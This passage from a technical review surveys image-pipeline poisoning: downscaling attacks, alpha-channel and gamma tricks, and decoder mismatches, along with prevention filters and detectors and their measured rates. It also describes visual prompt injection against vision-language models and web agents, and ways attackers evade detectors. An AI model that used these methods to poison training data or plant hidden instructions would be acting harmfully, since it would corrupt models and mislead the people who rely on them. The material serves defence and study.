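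A wrong guess about the output size usually makes the attack fail. The earlier picture, 1,792 pixels a side, was prepared for nearest-neighbour scaling to 224. If the operator shrinks it to 256 instead, the scaler samples every seventh pixel rather than every eighth. The new sampling points coincide with the prepared ones only once in eight along each side, so about one pixel in 64 of the result belongs to the target. The model receives the harmless source image with some scattered odd dots.

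An attacker who doesn't know which settings will be used can prepare images for several. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) did this for scaling methods. Images made for the method in use planted the backdoor, and the rest had no effect on the model. This approach requires poisoning a larger share of the images. YOLOv3, a popular object detector, has three common input sizes, so an attacker who prepared separate images for each would need three times as many.

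Random cropping before the shrinking step should be even more disruptive. If the pipeline trims a random number of pixels from the left and top edges and then shrinks the image eightfold, it samples the pixels the attacker prepared only when both numbers are multiples of eight, about one time in 64. Many training programs choose a new crop on every pass through the data, so the model would get the hidden picture in about one pass in 64 and the harmless one otherwise. If the crop also varies in size, the shrinking ratio changes and even that chance mostly disappears. These odds are calculated for nearest-neighbour scaling, and neither Quiring and Rieck nor Reif and colleagues report testing them.

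Xiao, Chen and colleagues reached a similar view by reasoning through the common steps. Blurring, sharpening or rotating an image by an arbitrary angle before scaling tends to spoil the effect, particularly for bilinear and bicubic methods, while mirroring may leave it intact. They add that an attacker can often compensate for a fixed step known in advance, but not for a random one. None of these steps helps after the image has been shrunk, because the hidden picture has already appeared.

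The order of steps also determines what a reviewer sees. The downloader described earlier shrinks pictures to fit a 256-pixel square before saving them, so a picture prepared for that step would already show its target in the saved files. If a picture were prepared for a later reduction from 256 to 224 pixels, the target would be very hard to hide, because even nearest-neighbour scaling would use about 77% of the pixels. The danger is greatest when people review full-size originals and the training program shrinks them in memory without saving the smaller copies.

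## Defences against scaling attacks

A curator can defend against scaling attacks through prevention or detection. Prevention means changing how the pipeline shrinks images so that the hidden picture never reaches the training array. Detection means examining the large image for signs of tampering.

A curator who prevents scaling attacks by switching to a safe scaling method trains on harmless pictures, but doesn't learn that anyone tried to poison them. Whoever did so may also have supplied files poisoned in other ways. And if the curator publishes the full-size images, other people may shrink them with an unsafe method. Detection can alert the curator to these risks, but it misses some attacks. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) therefore recommends using both prevention and detection.

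### Making every pixel count

Scaling attacks work because some scaling methods ignore most of an image's pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues conclude that a safe method needs a kernel at least as wide as the step between windows (σ ≥ β), so that it uses every pixel, and should weight all pixels equally. Area averaging meets both conditions.

In the earlier eightfold example with nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker could change the new pixel from 200 to 40 by darkening one pixel in a block of 64. With area averaging, the attacker has to turn 51 of the 64 pixels black and darken another slightly to get the same result, which ruins the large picture.

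Quiring, Klein and colleagues tested area averaging against attacks designed specifically for it. Every attack image turned into the target when scaled down, but the target was also visible in every image at full size. The attacker typically had to change about half the pixels, and 28% in the most favourable cases. The target remained visible even when the source pictures were chosen to resemble it.

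Smoothing, usually called antialiasing, is a less strict version of the same idea. Every pixel in the window counts, but those near the centre count for more. In an eightfold reduction, Pillow's bilinear window is 16 pixels wide and its bicubic window is 32, so neighbouring windows overlap and an attacker can't set one new pixel without changing others. When the researchers limited how much an attack on Pillow could change the large image, it failed on all 120 image pairs with bilinear scaling. With bicubic scaling, it produced the target image once, but left obvious traces.

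Safe scaling takes longer than nearest-neighbour scaling, and equal weighting can blur detail that a model needs. Equal weighting also dilutes the attacker's pixels without removing them. One pixel with a value of 40 among pixels with a value of 200 barely changes the average in an eightfold reduction, but lowers it to about 182 in a threefold one. In the tests, the diluted pixels were too weak to make a classifier report the target, but they sometimes stopped it from recognising the original.

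Those tests used a classifier that was already trained, and a residue too weak to fool it might still influence a model during training. The clean-label backdoors of Yang and colleagues needed changes of only 10 to 16 levels. But an attacker could add such a faint pattern directly, so hiding it with a scaling attack would gain little.

### Repairing pixels before scaling

For operators who have to keep an unsafe scaling method, for instance because an existing model depends on it, Quiring, Klein and colleagues designed filters that repair the image before scaling. The scaling method and output size determine which pixels the scaler will read. The median filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours that the scaler will also read. If most of the neighbours are close to 200, the result is close to 200, however dark the altered pixel was.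 To control the median, an attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window around it, which measures 16 by 16 pixels in an eightfold reduction.

A faster version, the random filter, copies one randomly chosen neighbour instead. Both filters stopped every attack that had worked against the unprotected scalers. They differ in how well they preserve the picture, measured by whether VGG19, a standard network, still made the same prediction as for the original.

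| Filter | Attack images: original prediction recovered | Clean images: prediction kept |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6–100% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Random | 88.1–97.7% | 89.1–98.0% |

The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio, but both filters were still almost ten times faster than passing the image through VGG19 once. The added time hardly matters in training, where the network processes each image many times, though it might matter in a real-time system.

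Attackers who knew about the median filter had to alter about 40% of the pixels in each window to have much success. Altering 20% already left clear traces, and people noticed the hidden picture in the vast majority of attack images.

The median filter is weaker against faint changes. Moving a median from 200 to 40 requires changing half the neighbouring pixels, but moving it by a few levels can take far fewer changes. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined scaling with attacks that fool a trained classifier through small alterations. With 20,000 queries to the model and a fixed limit on distortion, one attack succeeded on 53% of images when it worked on the small image directly. It succeeded on 90% when it exploited OpenCV's unprotected bilinear scaling and on 67% when the median filter was in place, so the filter removed much, but not all, of the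 advantage gained from scaling.

Gao and colleagues found no advantage they could exploit against the random filter. On average, it gives every pixel in the window equal weight, much as area averaging does. They did not test poisoning, but many clean-label attacks also rely on faint changes, so area averaging looks like the safer choice where an operator can choose the scaling method.

### What common libraries do by default

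In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) compared libraries to find out why scores for image generators varied with the software that computed them. They shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of eight. Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods produced a smooth circle. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, with their default settings, produced broken outlines that resembled the result of nearest-neighbour scaling.

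According to PyTorch's documentation, torchvision's resize function now smooths by default when it uses bilinear or bicubic scaling. Before version 0.17, the default smoothed images in Pillow's format but not tensors, PyTorch's own array format. Upgrading the library could therefore change the training array even if the files and the operator's code stayed the same.

TensorFlow still has smoothing off by default, according to a July 2024 copy of its documentation. So does Keras 3, a toolkit for building neural networks, according to R Documentation's *op_image_resize*. The evidence for OpenCV is a user forum thread, *Anti-aliased downscaling in opencv for ML preprocessing, is it possible?*, in which one participant writes that none of OpenCV's resizing methods smooth the image. Another objects that its area mode uses every source pixel, which is the property that matters against scaling attacks.

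| Function | Smooths by default when shrinking? |
|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear and bicubic | Yes |
| torchvision resize, Pillow images | Yes |
| torchvision resize, tensors | Yes since version 0.17 |
| TensorFlow resize | No, but offers it as an option |
| Keras 3 resize | No, but offers it as an option |
| OpenCV resize | No, but area mode reads every pixel |

Torchvision's smoothing option has no effect on nearest-neighbour scaling, which remains unsafe. An operator therefore has to check the scaling method as well as the smoothing option.

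Safe scaling methods have been available for years, but deployed systems don't always use them, as Trail of Bits showed in 2025 by attacking Gemini and other products.

### Comparing an image with its shrunken copy

Xiao, Chen and colleagues, who built the first automated scaling attacks, also proposed a way to detect them. The defender shrinks the image with the pipeline's scaling method, enlarges it back to full size and compares the result with the original. A clean photograph is blurred but otherwise the same, whereas an attack image is replaced by the hidden picture.

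Software can automate the comparison by calculating a similarity score. For the histogram score, it converts both versions to grey and counts the pixels at each brightness level from 0 to 255. If *h* and *h′* are the two lists of counts, the score is their cosine similarity, *h*·*h′* / (|*h*||*h′*|), which equals 1 when the proportions match. The colour-scattering score also takes pixel positions into account. For each brightness level, the software calculates the pixels' average distance from the centre of the image, then compares the two lists of averages in the same way.

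Quiring and Rieck tested both scores on their poisoned CIFAR-10 images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the histogram score detected 94.5% of the clean-label images, in which a faint second picture covers the whole area. The colour-scattering score detected 48.2%. Neither reliably detected the images that hid a small black square.

A small square barely affects a statistic computed over the whole picture. Suppose half the pixels in a 224-by-224 image have a value of 100 and the other half 200. Replacing some of the lighter pixels with a black 15-by-15 square changes 0.45% of the picture and lowers the histogram score from 1 to only about 0.99997. Shrinking and enlarging a clean photograph can easily change its histogram by more than that, so no threshold separates the altered image from a clean one.

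*Decamouflage* (Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2020) favoured detection because prevention can degrade images or be incompatible with existing systems. It proposed comparing the two versions pixel by pixel (mean squared error) or by brightness, contrast and structure (SSIM). These scores also average over the whole picture, so they too can miss small triggers.

### Looking for regular traces and damaged patches

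*Decamouflage* also proposed checking the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradients to fine stripes. A scaler reads pixels at regular intervals, so a scaling attack alters pixels at those intervals. This adds waves of particular frequencies, which appear as bright peaks in the spectrum. *Decamouflage* counted the peaks and treated more than one as a sign of an attack. But clean photographs can also have several peaks, for example when they show the evenly spaced bars of a radiator grille.

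Quiring, Müller and Rieck improved on this by calculating where an attack's peaks must be. If the pipeline's output is *m′* pixels high and *n′* wide, the peaks lie at (*c*ₘ + *k*₁*m′*, *c*ₙ + *k*₂*n′*), where (*c*ₘ, *c*ₙ) is the centre of the spectrum and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are whole numbers. For an output of 224 by 224 pixels, the peaks are 224 positions apart. The peak-spectrum method checks whether the spectrum is unusually strong at those positions. The peak-distance method finds the strongest point in the area around each expected peak and measures the distance between the two.

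These positions depend on the output size, so the test is easy for someone checking images for their own pipeline, but a curator who publishes images for others would have to repeat it for every size users are likely to choose.

The researchers also developed spatial methods, which examine the pixels directly. One repairs the image with the median filter and measures how much the repair changed it. Other versions look for small triggers by dividing the image into patches and checking whether one changed far more than the rest.

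### Detection rates in the 2023 evaluation

Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested these methods on ImageNet photographs, with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow. For each of the seven combinations of library and scaling algorithm, they used 585 attack images and 585 clean ones. They used half the images to set each detector's threshold at 1% false alarms and the other half to test it. The hidden picture replaced the whole image in one set of attacks and added only a black square of 225 pixels in the other.

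The reported accuracy is measured on equal numbers of clean and attack images, so a detector that never flags an image scores 50%. The table converts the reported averages into the share of attacks caught.

| Method | Whole picture hidden | Small square hidden | False alarms, small-square test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | 99.8% | 81% | 1.1% |
| Peak distance | 100% | 63% | 1.2% |
| Median repair, by patch | 94% | 54% | 0.9% |
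| Median repair, whole image (SSIM) | 99.7% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Histogram | 98% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Colour scattering | 13% | 4% | 0.8% |

On small squares, the patch method caught only slightly more than half of the attacks. Its accuracy was 76%, but much of that figure comes from clean images it correctly accepted. The researchers nevertheless describe the spatial approach as detecting at least three out of four attacks.

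Several further tests favoured the frequency methods. These methods stayed over 99% accurate when the hidden picture was blended in at 30% strength, as in the clean-label attack of Quiring and Rieck. A detector calibrated on one trigger worked about equally well on others, which is useful because a defender rarely knows the trigger in advance. However, accuracy did vary with the trigger's appearance. For example, the peak-spectrum method was 93% accurate for a slightly larger black circle but 79% for a multicoloured square.

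Even a 1% false-alarm rate creates a lot of checking when few images are poisoned. If 100 images in a million were poisoned, the peak-spectrum method would catch about 81 and wrongly flag about 10,700 clean ones. Roughly one alarm in 130 would be correct, far better than the one in 2,800 estimated earlier for human reviewers.

Taking a majority vote among four methods reduced false alarms to zero and caught 73% of the small squares. But the test included only about 290 clean photographs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

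### Attackers who anticipate the detector

All of these rates apply only to an attacker who does not try to avoid detection. When Quiring and Rieck adapted their clean-label attack to evade the histogram score, both early scores became much less reliable, and the poison still worked almost as well as before.

The frequency methods also failed against an attacker who knew about them. In tests by Quiring, Müller and Rieck, the peak-spectrum method's accuracy on small triggers fell from 87% to about 33%, while the backdoor's success rate stayed at about 77%. Evading the method weakened the attack more when the attacker hid a whole picture. At the strongest setting, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 73%, and the images lost brightness and contrast.

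The researchers expect spatial methods to resist adaptive attacks better. Enlarging an image normally uses every pixel several times, so a hidden picture that appears when the image is shrunk should remain when it is enlarged again. The median repair is hard to manipulate because the median filter is. The researchers base these arguments on how the methods work and did not test them with adaptive attacks. They acknowledge that dividing an image into patches may introduce a new weakness.

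Gao and colleagues made faint alterations that evaded all three kinds of detector from *Decamouflage*, including the shrink-and-enlarge comparison, because the enlarged copy hardly differed from the original.

A curator looking for small triggers therefore has to choose between frequency methods that a prepared attacker can evade and a patch method that misses nearly half of attacks even when the attacker hasn't tried to evade it. This is a good reason to make safe scaling the main defence and use detection mostly for auditing the collection.

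### What safe scaling leaves open

Scaling attacks rely on an image looking different after it is downscaled. Area averaging prevents this by making the small image look like the large one. Other poisoning can still survive averaging, including a faint pattern spread over many neighbouring pixels or a visible trigger that reviewers overlook.

A picture can also look different at different sizes even when the scaler gives every pixel equal weight. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated textured scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, that contained written instructions. AI models that read images usually missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but could read it at 64 by 64. Broad areas of light and dark form the letters, so averaging makes them easier to see, much as a mosaic becomes clearer from across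 a room.

The usual defences made almost no difference. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 68% of 100 images. With area averaging, a small median filter, blurring, or JPEG compression followed by area averaging, the rate was between 67% and 69%.

A better defence was a detector that compares the text a model reads in the full-size image with the text it reads in nine smaller copies. The researchers calibrated it on 30 of the 100 images and tested it on the other 70, where it lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. It rejected none of 70 clean images. When attackers had adapted to the detector, it lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. But the model has to read each image ten times, which would take a lot of computation for a dataset of millions of images.

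The study tested hidden instructions on already trained models and did not train any models on such images. Average success in the main experiment also fell from 58.75% at an output size of 64 pixels a side to 6.85% at 224, a common input size for classifiers. Every image started at 512 pixels a side, so the 6.85% figure reflects a reduction of only about 2.3 times, and larger originals might behave differently.

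Zhao and colleagues used AI models to check whether the text was hidden, so people might have noticed it at full size. Reviewers would be more likely to notice such changes if they also looked at the shrunken images.

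## Transparency and gamma settings that models ignore

A PNG file can show one picture on screen and give a model a different one because it contains settings that change how its pixels look. Viewers usually apply these settings, but many training loaders ignore them. This mismatch doesn't depend on shrinking the image, so safe scaling doesn't prevent it. Most of the research concerns transparency, though PNG's gamma field, which affects brightness, can have a similar effect.

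### Blending one pixel

In an image with an alpha channel, each pixel has a stored value and an opacity, called alpha, that runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). To display the pixel, a viewer blends it with a background:

displayed value = alpha × stored value + (1 − alpha) × background

Suppose a pixel has a stored grey of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an alpha of 0.25. On a white background it shows as 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, a light grey. A loader that drops the alpha channel passes on 0.2, a dark grey.

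If the pixel next to it is black, with a stored value of 0 and an alpha of 0.2, that pixel also shows as 0.8 on white. A person sees an even patch of light grey, but the model receives two different values. The table shows both pixels on other backgrounds, including the default greys that *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) lists for two common viewers.

| Background | Stored 0.2, alpha 0.25 | Stored 0, alpha 0.2 |
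|---|---|---|
| White (web browsers) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mid-grey (Mac Preview) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Dark grey (Windows 10 Photos) | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Black | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| None, because the loader drops alpha | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The two pixels match on a white background but differ slightly on any darker one. Across a whole image, these differences can reveal the outline of the hidden picture, so two reviewers who open the same file in different programs may disagree about what it shows.

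The result also depends on whether the viewer applies the formula to stored values or to light intensities. Xia and Chen apply it to stored values. Adler, Boutell and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, give the same formula but recommend applying it to light intensities, which would make the two pixels appear on white as about 0.88 and 0.90.

The same mismatch can occur without an attacker. Adler and colleagues warn that some editing tools have redacted parts of pictures by making them fully transparent, which leaves the original pixels in the file. A person sees a blank patch, but a loader that discards the alpha channel recovers the hidden face or text.

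### The AlphaDog tests

Xia and Chen's attack, AlphaDog, puts two pictures in one file, one for people and one for software that drops the alpha (transparency) channel. In one example, people see a 20 mph speed limit sign, but ChatGPT read it as 75 mph.

Xia and Chen read the loading code of 80 open-source models and tested 20 cloud services to find out how many were exposed. Of the 100 systems, 98 dropped the alpha channel. The exceptions were Google's Bard chatbot and Cloud Vision service, which blended images onto a solid colour. OpenCV's standard reading function returns only the colour channels by default. Pillow and TensorFlow can read alpha, but programmers usually discard it.

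The 80 open-source models include at least 15 versions of one object detector, YOLOv3, so the survey is better evidence of a common programming habit than of a flaw in 98 unrelated systems. It also describes the situation around January 2024, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have since told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem.

Some newer tools blend transparent images onto a background by default. Kornia's *RGBA* page documents a conversion function that uses a white background unless the caller chooses another. According to a forum post, *RGBA -> RGB default background color vs padding color*, the image processor for the Pixtral model also blends onto white but then pads the picture with black, so a transparent logo could end up on a white rectangle with a black border. White may not be what the image's creator intended, but the person who replied to githubusersel on the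 OpenCLIP forum expected it to be right more often than black.

Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack images: 2,000 PNGs, 4,000 files in four other formats, and 500 images designed for systems that blend. They report a 100% success rate on every system that could open the file. This rate is less surprising because the model correctly identifies the picture it receives, whereas most attacks on finished models have to trick the model into misreading a picture.

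The main obstacle was the file format. The table shows how many loading libraries and cloud services the attack worked on. It counts Google's Cloud Vision once, although the published results appear to list it twice.

| Format | Loading libraries (of 5) | Cloud services (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 5 | 20 |
| GIF | 4 | 9 |
| TIFF | 4 | 7 |
| WebP | 3 | 7 |
| SVG | 0 | 2 |

The failures were error messages about unsupported formats, so they don't show that any system handled transparency safely. GIF pixels can only be fully opaque or fully transparent, so the pictures displayed from GIF files were probably much cruder than those from PNG files.

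When a pipeline converts a PNG to JPEG, the converter either blends the picture with a background or drops the alpha channel, and people and models receive the same picture from then on. Reviewers can tell which picture resulted by looking at the saved JPEGs, but not from the original PNGs alone.

Xia and Chen also showed attack images to 20 people aged 18 to 45. All of them identified the picture meant for human viewers and noticed nothing unusual. But the group was so small that, even if one person in ten could spot traces of the hidden picture, there would be about a 12% chance that none of the 20 would.

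For grey backgrounds, Xia and Chen relied on a calculation of the mean squared difference between the intended picture and the displayed one, which was below 0.08 for all 500 images designed for blending systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.08 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.28 per pixel, which could be easy to see. The limit alone therefore doesn't show that the hidden picture is invisible in those viewers.

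### Why the hidden picture is usually dark and grey

Blending onto white can lighten a pixel but can't darken it. A stored value of 0.6 can appear as anything from 0.6 to 1, depending on alpha. So the hidden picture shows through wherever it is lighter than the picture meant for people.

Xia and Chen demonstrated this with a picture of a husky hidden behind a picture of a cat. When the two pictures shared 20% of their brightness distribution, the dog was clearly visible. At 5%, only its silhouette was visible, and with no overlap it disappeared.

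Grey backgrounds make the limit stricter. To hide the picture on them too, Xia and Chen confined it to the darkest fifth of the brightness range, so the model receives no pixel value above 51 out of 255. The systems they tested could still recognise such pictures, but a filter that rejects very dark images might remove them if it runs after the loader drops alpha.

Colour also limits the attack, because each pixel has a single alpha value for its red, green and blue components. A blue pixel with stored values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and an alpha of 0.5 appears on a white background as 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which is a paler blue. Xia and Chen therefore describe the attack as working only on grey images and on grey areas of colour images, such as the number on a road sign. X-rays and other medical scans are more exposed than ordinary photographs because they are grey throughout.

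Neither limit applies to fully transparent areas. Where alpha is 0, the displayed value equals the background whatever value is stored, so an apparently blank area can hide a bright, colourful picture, as in the redaction example. The visible part of the image then has to fit in the remaining space, as with a logo or a product photographed on a plain background. A PNG whose visible parts are in colour can therefore still be unsafe.

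### The histogram detector

Xia and Chen's detector looks for the separation in brightness that keeps the hidden picture out of sight. It drops the alpha channel to recover the picture that a typical model would receive, then blends the file onto each of the 256 possible grey backgrounds to produce the pictures that a person might see. It calculates how much the brightness histogram of each blended picture overlaps with that of the picture without alpha, and flags the file if the overlap is below 5% for any background.

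They tested the detector on 1,000 ordinary PNGs from the web and 1,000 attack images, of which 800 targeted systems that drop alpha and 200 targeted systems that blend. It flagged every attack image and no ordinary one. Because the test included only 1,000 ordinary files, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 files in a million.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how many of the ordinary files were transparent, which Xia and Chen do not report. A fully opaque PNG looks the same with or without its alpha channel, so its histograms overlap completely and it can't cause a false alarm, but a harmless transparent file can. Suppose a thin black drawing covers 3% of an image, and the transparent pixels around it are also stored as black. Dropping alpha makes the whole image black, while blending onto white makes only 3% of it black. The histograms overlap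 by only 3%, so the detector flags the file. The alarm is still useful even though the drawing isn't an attack, because a loader that drops alpha would give the model a plain black rectangle.

The hidden picture has to be darker than the displayed one at each pixel, but the two can still share many brightness levels because a histogram doesn't record where pixels are. Xia and Chen therefore go too far when they argue that an attacker can't evade the detector by making the histograms overlap without also making the hidden picture visible.

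Attacks on small areas are a bigger problem. If the grey face of a road sign covers 10% of a street photograph and the rest is opaque, at least 90% of the pixels are the same in both versions. That overlap is far above 5%, so the detector would miss the kind of local attack that Xia and Chen propose, unless it examined the sign separately. The reported 100% detection rate applies to attacks that hid a whole picture.

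Comparing the two versions pixel by pixel would avoid these problems, since any large difference means the file can appear in more than one way, but it would also flag every ordinary logo with a transparent background. Blending every image onto one fixed colour before review would be simpler for most pipelines. Either approach has to cover all the ways a PNG can store transparency. Adler and colleagues describe PNGs with no full alpha channel that instead list an opacity for each palette colour or mark one colour as transparent.

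### Demonstrated and proposed poisoning

Xia and Chen list data poisoning as a possible use of AlphaDog, but they tested it only on already trained systems, and trained no model on its images. Their 100% success rate is therefore not evidence that the attack can plant a backdoor or cause any other lasting change in a model.

In *Transparency Attacks*, McKee and Noever (2024) trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on two classes of pictures that looked the same to a person. One class contained ordinary pictures of passenger planes. The other, labelled "Blended Attacks", contained the same planes with a mushroom cloud hidden behind them. The model told the two classes apart with 100% accuracy.

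This shows that a picture hidden by the alpha channel can pass through a training loader and that a model can learn from it. But the task was very easy, since the model only had to tell planes from mushroom clouds. If every file hid the same mushroom cloud, as the description suggests, the mushroom cloud class was little more than one picture repeated.

The experiment also didn't test whether the hidden pictures could make a model fail on ordinary images. To test this, McKee and Noever would have had to label the altered pictures "plane", mix them with clean data, train a model on the mixture, and measure how often it mistook ordinary photographs of mushroom clouds for planes. They describe their result as poisoning, but it is closer to a demonstration of how poisoned data could be delivered.

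Such an attack would probably work. In the traffic-sign experiments by Reif and colleagues, pictures of one sign turned into pictures of another when shrunk, and the trained model confused the two signs almost every time. Dropping alpha would affect a model in much the same way, and the attacker would not need to guess the output size. The main uncertainty is brightness, because a model trained on very dark grey pictures might not respond in the same way to normally lit colour pictures.

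The rest of the evidence from 2024 concerns models that had already been trained. McKee and Noever list 16 such models, including ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, that described only the hidden picture. The displayed picture was convincing only in a viewer with a light background, and the two pictures had to be grey and similar in tone, which often meant adjusting them by hand.

Noever and McKee (2024), in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems*, produced a version of the alpha-channel attack for dark backgrounds and extended the attack to Google's Gemini, which described a satellite picture of a motorway as a mushroom cloud. They discuss dataset poisoning as a threat but report no new training experiment. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) moved the attack from still images to object detection in video.

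Noever and McKee believe that fixing the problem would require retraining models and redesigning them to accept transparency. This seems wrong for models already trained on clean data. The loader discards alpha before the model receives anything, so an operator can fix the loader without changing the model. Noever and McKee's earlier attack had worked poorly on Bard, which Xia and Chen found blends transparent images onto a solid colour. But fixing the loader would not undo what a model has already learned from poisoned images.

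### The PNG gamma field

Blending removes transparency but does not affect a PNG's gamma field, an optional number that specifies how the stored values relate to brightness. Adler and colleagues give a formula for viewers that apply it:

displayed value = stored value^(1 / (file gamma × display gamma))

A typical display has a gamma of 2.2, and a typical file has a gamma of 1/2.2, or about 0.45. Their product is 1, so the stored values do not change. If the file's gamma is 0.02 instead, the product is 0.044 and the exponent is its reciprocal, about 22.7. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to that power makes it much smaller unless it was very close to 1.

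| Stored value | Displayed with a file gamma of 0.02 | Passed on by a loader that ignores gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

On screen, pixels with stored values up to about 0.8 look almost black, and the visible picture comes from small differences among the lightest pixels. In the training array, those differences are faint and the rest of the image is fully visible. Viewers apply the gamma formula to red, green and blue separately, so the effect also works with colour pictures, whereas AlphaDog is limited to grey ones.

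Martin's *The Gamma Trick* describes a PNG that showed one picture as a thumbnail on Reddit and another when a user clicked on it. The website's software ignored the gamma field when it made the thumbnail, but the browser applied it to the full image. In the simplest version, the thumbnail looked washed out and had a faint halo from the other picture, but Martin reduced both faults. He had first seen the trick on a message board a few years earlier.

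A bug report on the Go programming language's *image/png* package describes a similar file. It should have shown a pear, but after a user opened it with the package and saved it again, the Chromium browser showed an apple. The package had ignored the gamma field and left it out of the new file. A maintainer replied that a proper fix would require a new way of representing colour spaces in Go. Re-saving the file at least made its appearance consistent, so a reviewer who checked the new copy would see the apple that a model would receive.

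### Which software applies gamma and colour profiles

Martin wrote in 2017 that most browsers applied the gamma field correctly but most image-processing libraries did not. Browsers were less consistent in 2000, when tests in libpng's *Browser Gamma-Consistency Test* found that Mozilla corrected gamma, Netscape 4.7 did not, and Internet Explorer 5 appeared to assume a different display.

The evidence about how current training loaders handle gamma is much weaker, and there seems to be no survey comparable to Xia and Chen's survey of transparency. The PNG standard encourages software to use the gamma field but doesn't require it, so a loader that follows the standard may do either. An operator can check a particular loader by using it to open two copies of a PNG that differ only in their gamma fields. If the resulting arrays are identical, the loader ignores gamma.

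Image files, including JPEGs and PNGs, can also contain an ICC profile, a detailed description of how to turn stored numbers into visible colours. A profile can change hue as well as brightness, so ignoring one may leave a photograph slightly dull or, if the profile is unusual, give it very different colours. The same test works for profiles, using copies of an image with and without one.

A PNG can contain both a colour profile and a gamma field, and the two can conflict. Adler and colleagues specify that the profile takes priority, but only in software that supports it. Other software may use the gamma field instead, and software that does not manage colour will typically ignore both. Two reviewers could therefore see different versions of the same image, and a model could receive a third.

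No known poisoning experiment has used the gamma field or an embedded colour profile. Martin's example and the Go bug report show that gamma can make the picture a person sees differ from the one software loads, but neither involved training a model. A loader that ignores the gamma field passes on the stored picture every time, so there is no obvious technical reason poisoning would fail. The evidence for colour profiles is even weaker because it comes from the format's rules rather than a working attack.

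High-dynamic-range (HDR) photographs can also look different to a person than to a model. Some contain an ordinary image and a gain map, a second layer that specifies how much to adjust each pixel on an HDR screen. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) used gain maps to show people a different picture from the ordinary image that a model checks. The study tested whether this could get images past content moderation and manipulate AI agents. In a training pipeline, a reviewer with an HDR screen might approve a harmless picture while the loader reads the ordinary image, which shows something else. A reviewer with a standard screen would probably see the same image as the model.

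## Colour conversion and differences between decoders

Transparency and gamma cause mismatches because one program applies a setting that another ignores. But two programs can produce different pixel values from the same JPEG even when both read every setting and follow the standard. These differences are unintended and usually tiny. An attacker can gain more by altering the colour channels themselves, because people overlook changes there that a model can learn.

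### Why two correct decoders disagree

A JPEG file describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 coefficients, which give the strengths of 64 wave patterns. The decoder recovers each pixel by adding up the patterns at that point, a calculation called the inverse discrete cosine transform. The calculation uses cosines with endless decimals, so every decoder approximates them, and some use a faster, less accurate version of the calculation. Decoders round the results to whole numbers, so if two decoders calculate 120.49 and 120.51 for the same pixel, they store 120 and 121.

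In a 2019 paper, Li and colleagues described swapped colour channels as a "silent error". They also note that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree bit for bit, and found that TensorFlow's default JPEG decoding method could be the fast or the accurate one, depending on the system. The same training script could therefore produce different arrays from the same image on two computers.

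Decoders also differ in how they convert YCbCr to RGB. Y is the brightness, and Cb and Cr are colour values that both equal 128 for grey. According to Li and colleagues, Pillow calculates red as Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128), while OpenCV uses 1.403. For a pixel with Y = 100 and Cr = 231, the red values are 244.406 and 244.509, which round to 244 and 245.

### How much accuracy a change of decoder costs

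The 2021 study *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* ran 13 trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs decoded with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. For each classifier, accuracy varied by at most 0.04 percentage points among the three. With DALI, Nvidia's loading library, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher.

*SysNoise* suggests that this happens because the models are tested on images loaded with a different library from the one used in training. Its classifiers were trained on images loaded with DALI, and switching to the other decoders lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, by 0.98 points. The average and worst drops were the same, so one bad decoder was not the cause. The 2021 study describes its models as trained with Pillow, but four of its DALI scores match those of DALI-trained models in *SysNoise* to two decimal places, so the two papers may well have used the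 same models. DALI also resized the training images, so resizing may account for part of the drop.

The loss depended on the model and the task. The smallest ResNet lost about two points, while a mid-sized Swin transformer lost 0.18. Object detectors trained with Pillow lost at most 0.04 points when the decoder changed.

*SysNoise* also trained ResNet-50 separately with each of three decoders, and once with a decoder picked at random during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

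| Decoder in training | Tested with Pillow | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.4 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| OpenCV | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| FFmpeg | 75.7 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Random choice | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.4 |

Here FFmpeg differs from the other two decoders by about a point, although the 2021 study found almost no gap. Different versions or settings might explain the conflict, so recording only the decoder's name is not enough. Choosing the decoder at random nearly closed the gap without reducing accuracy.

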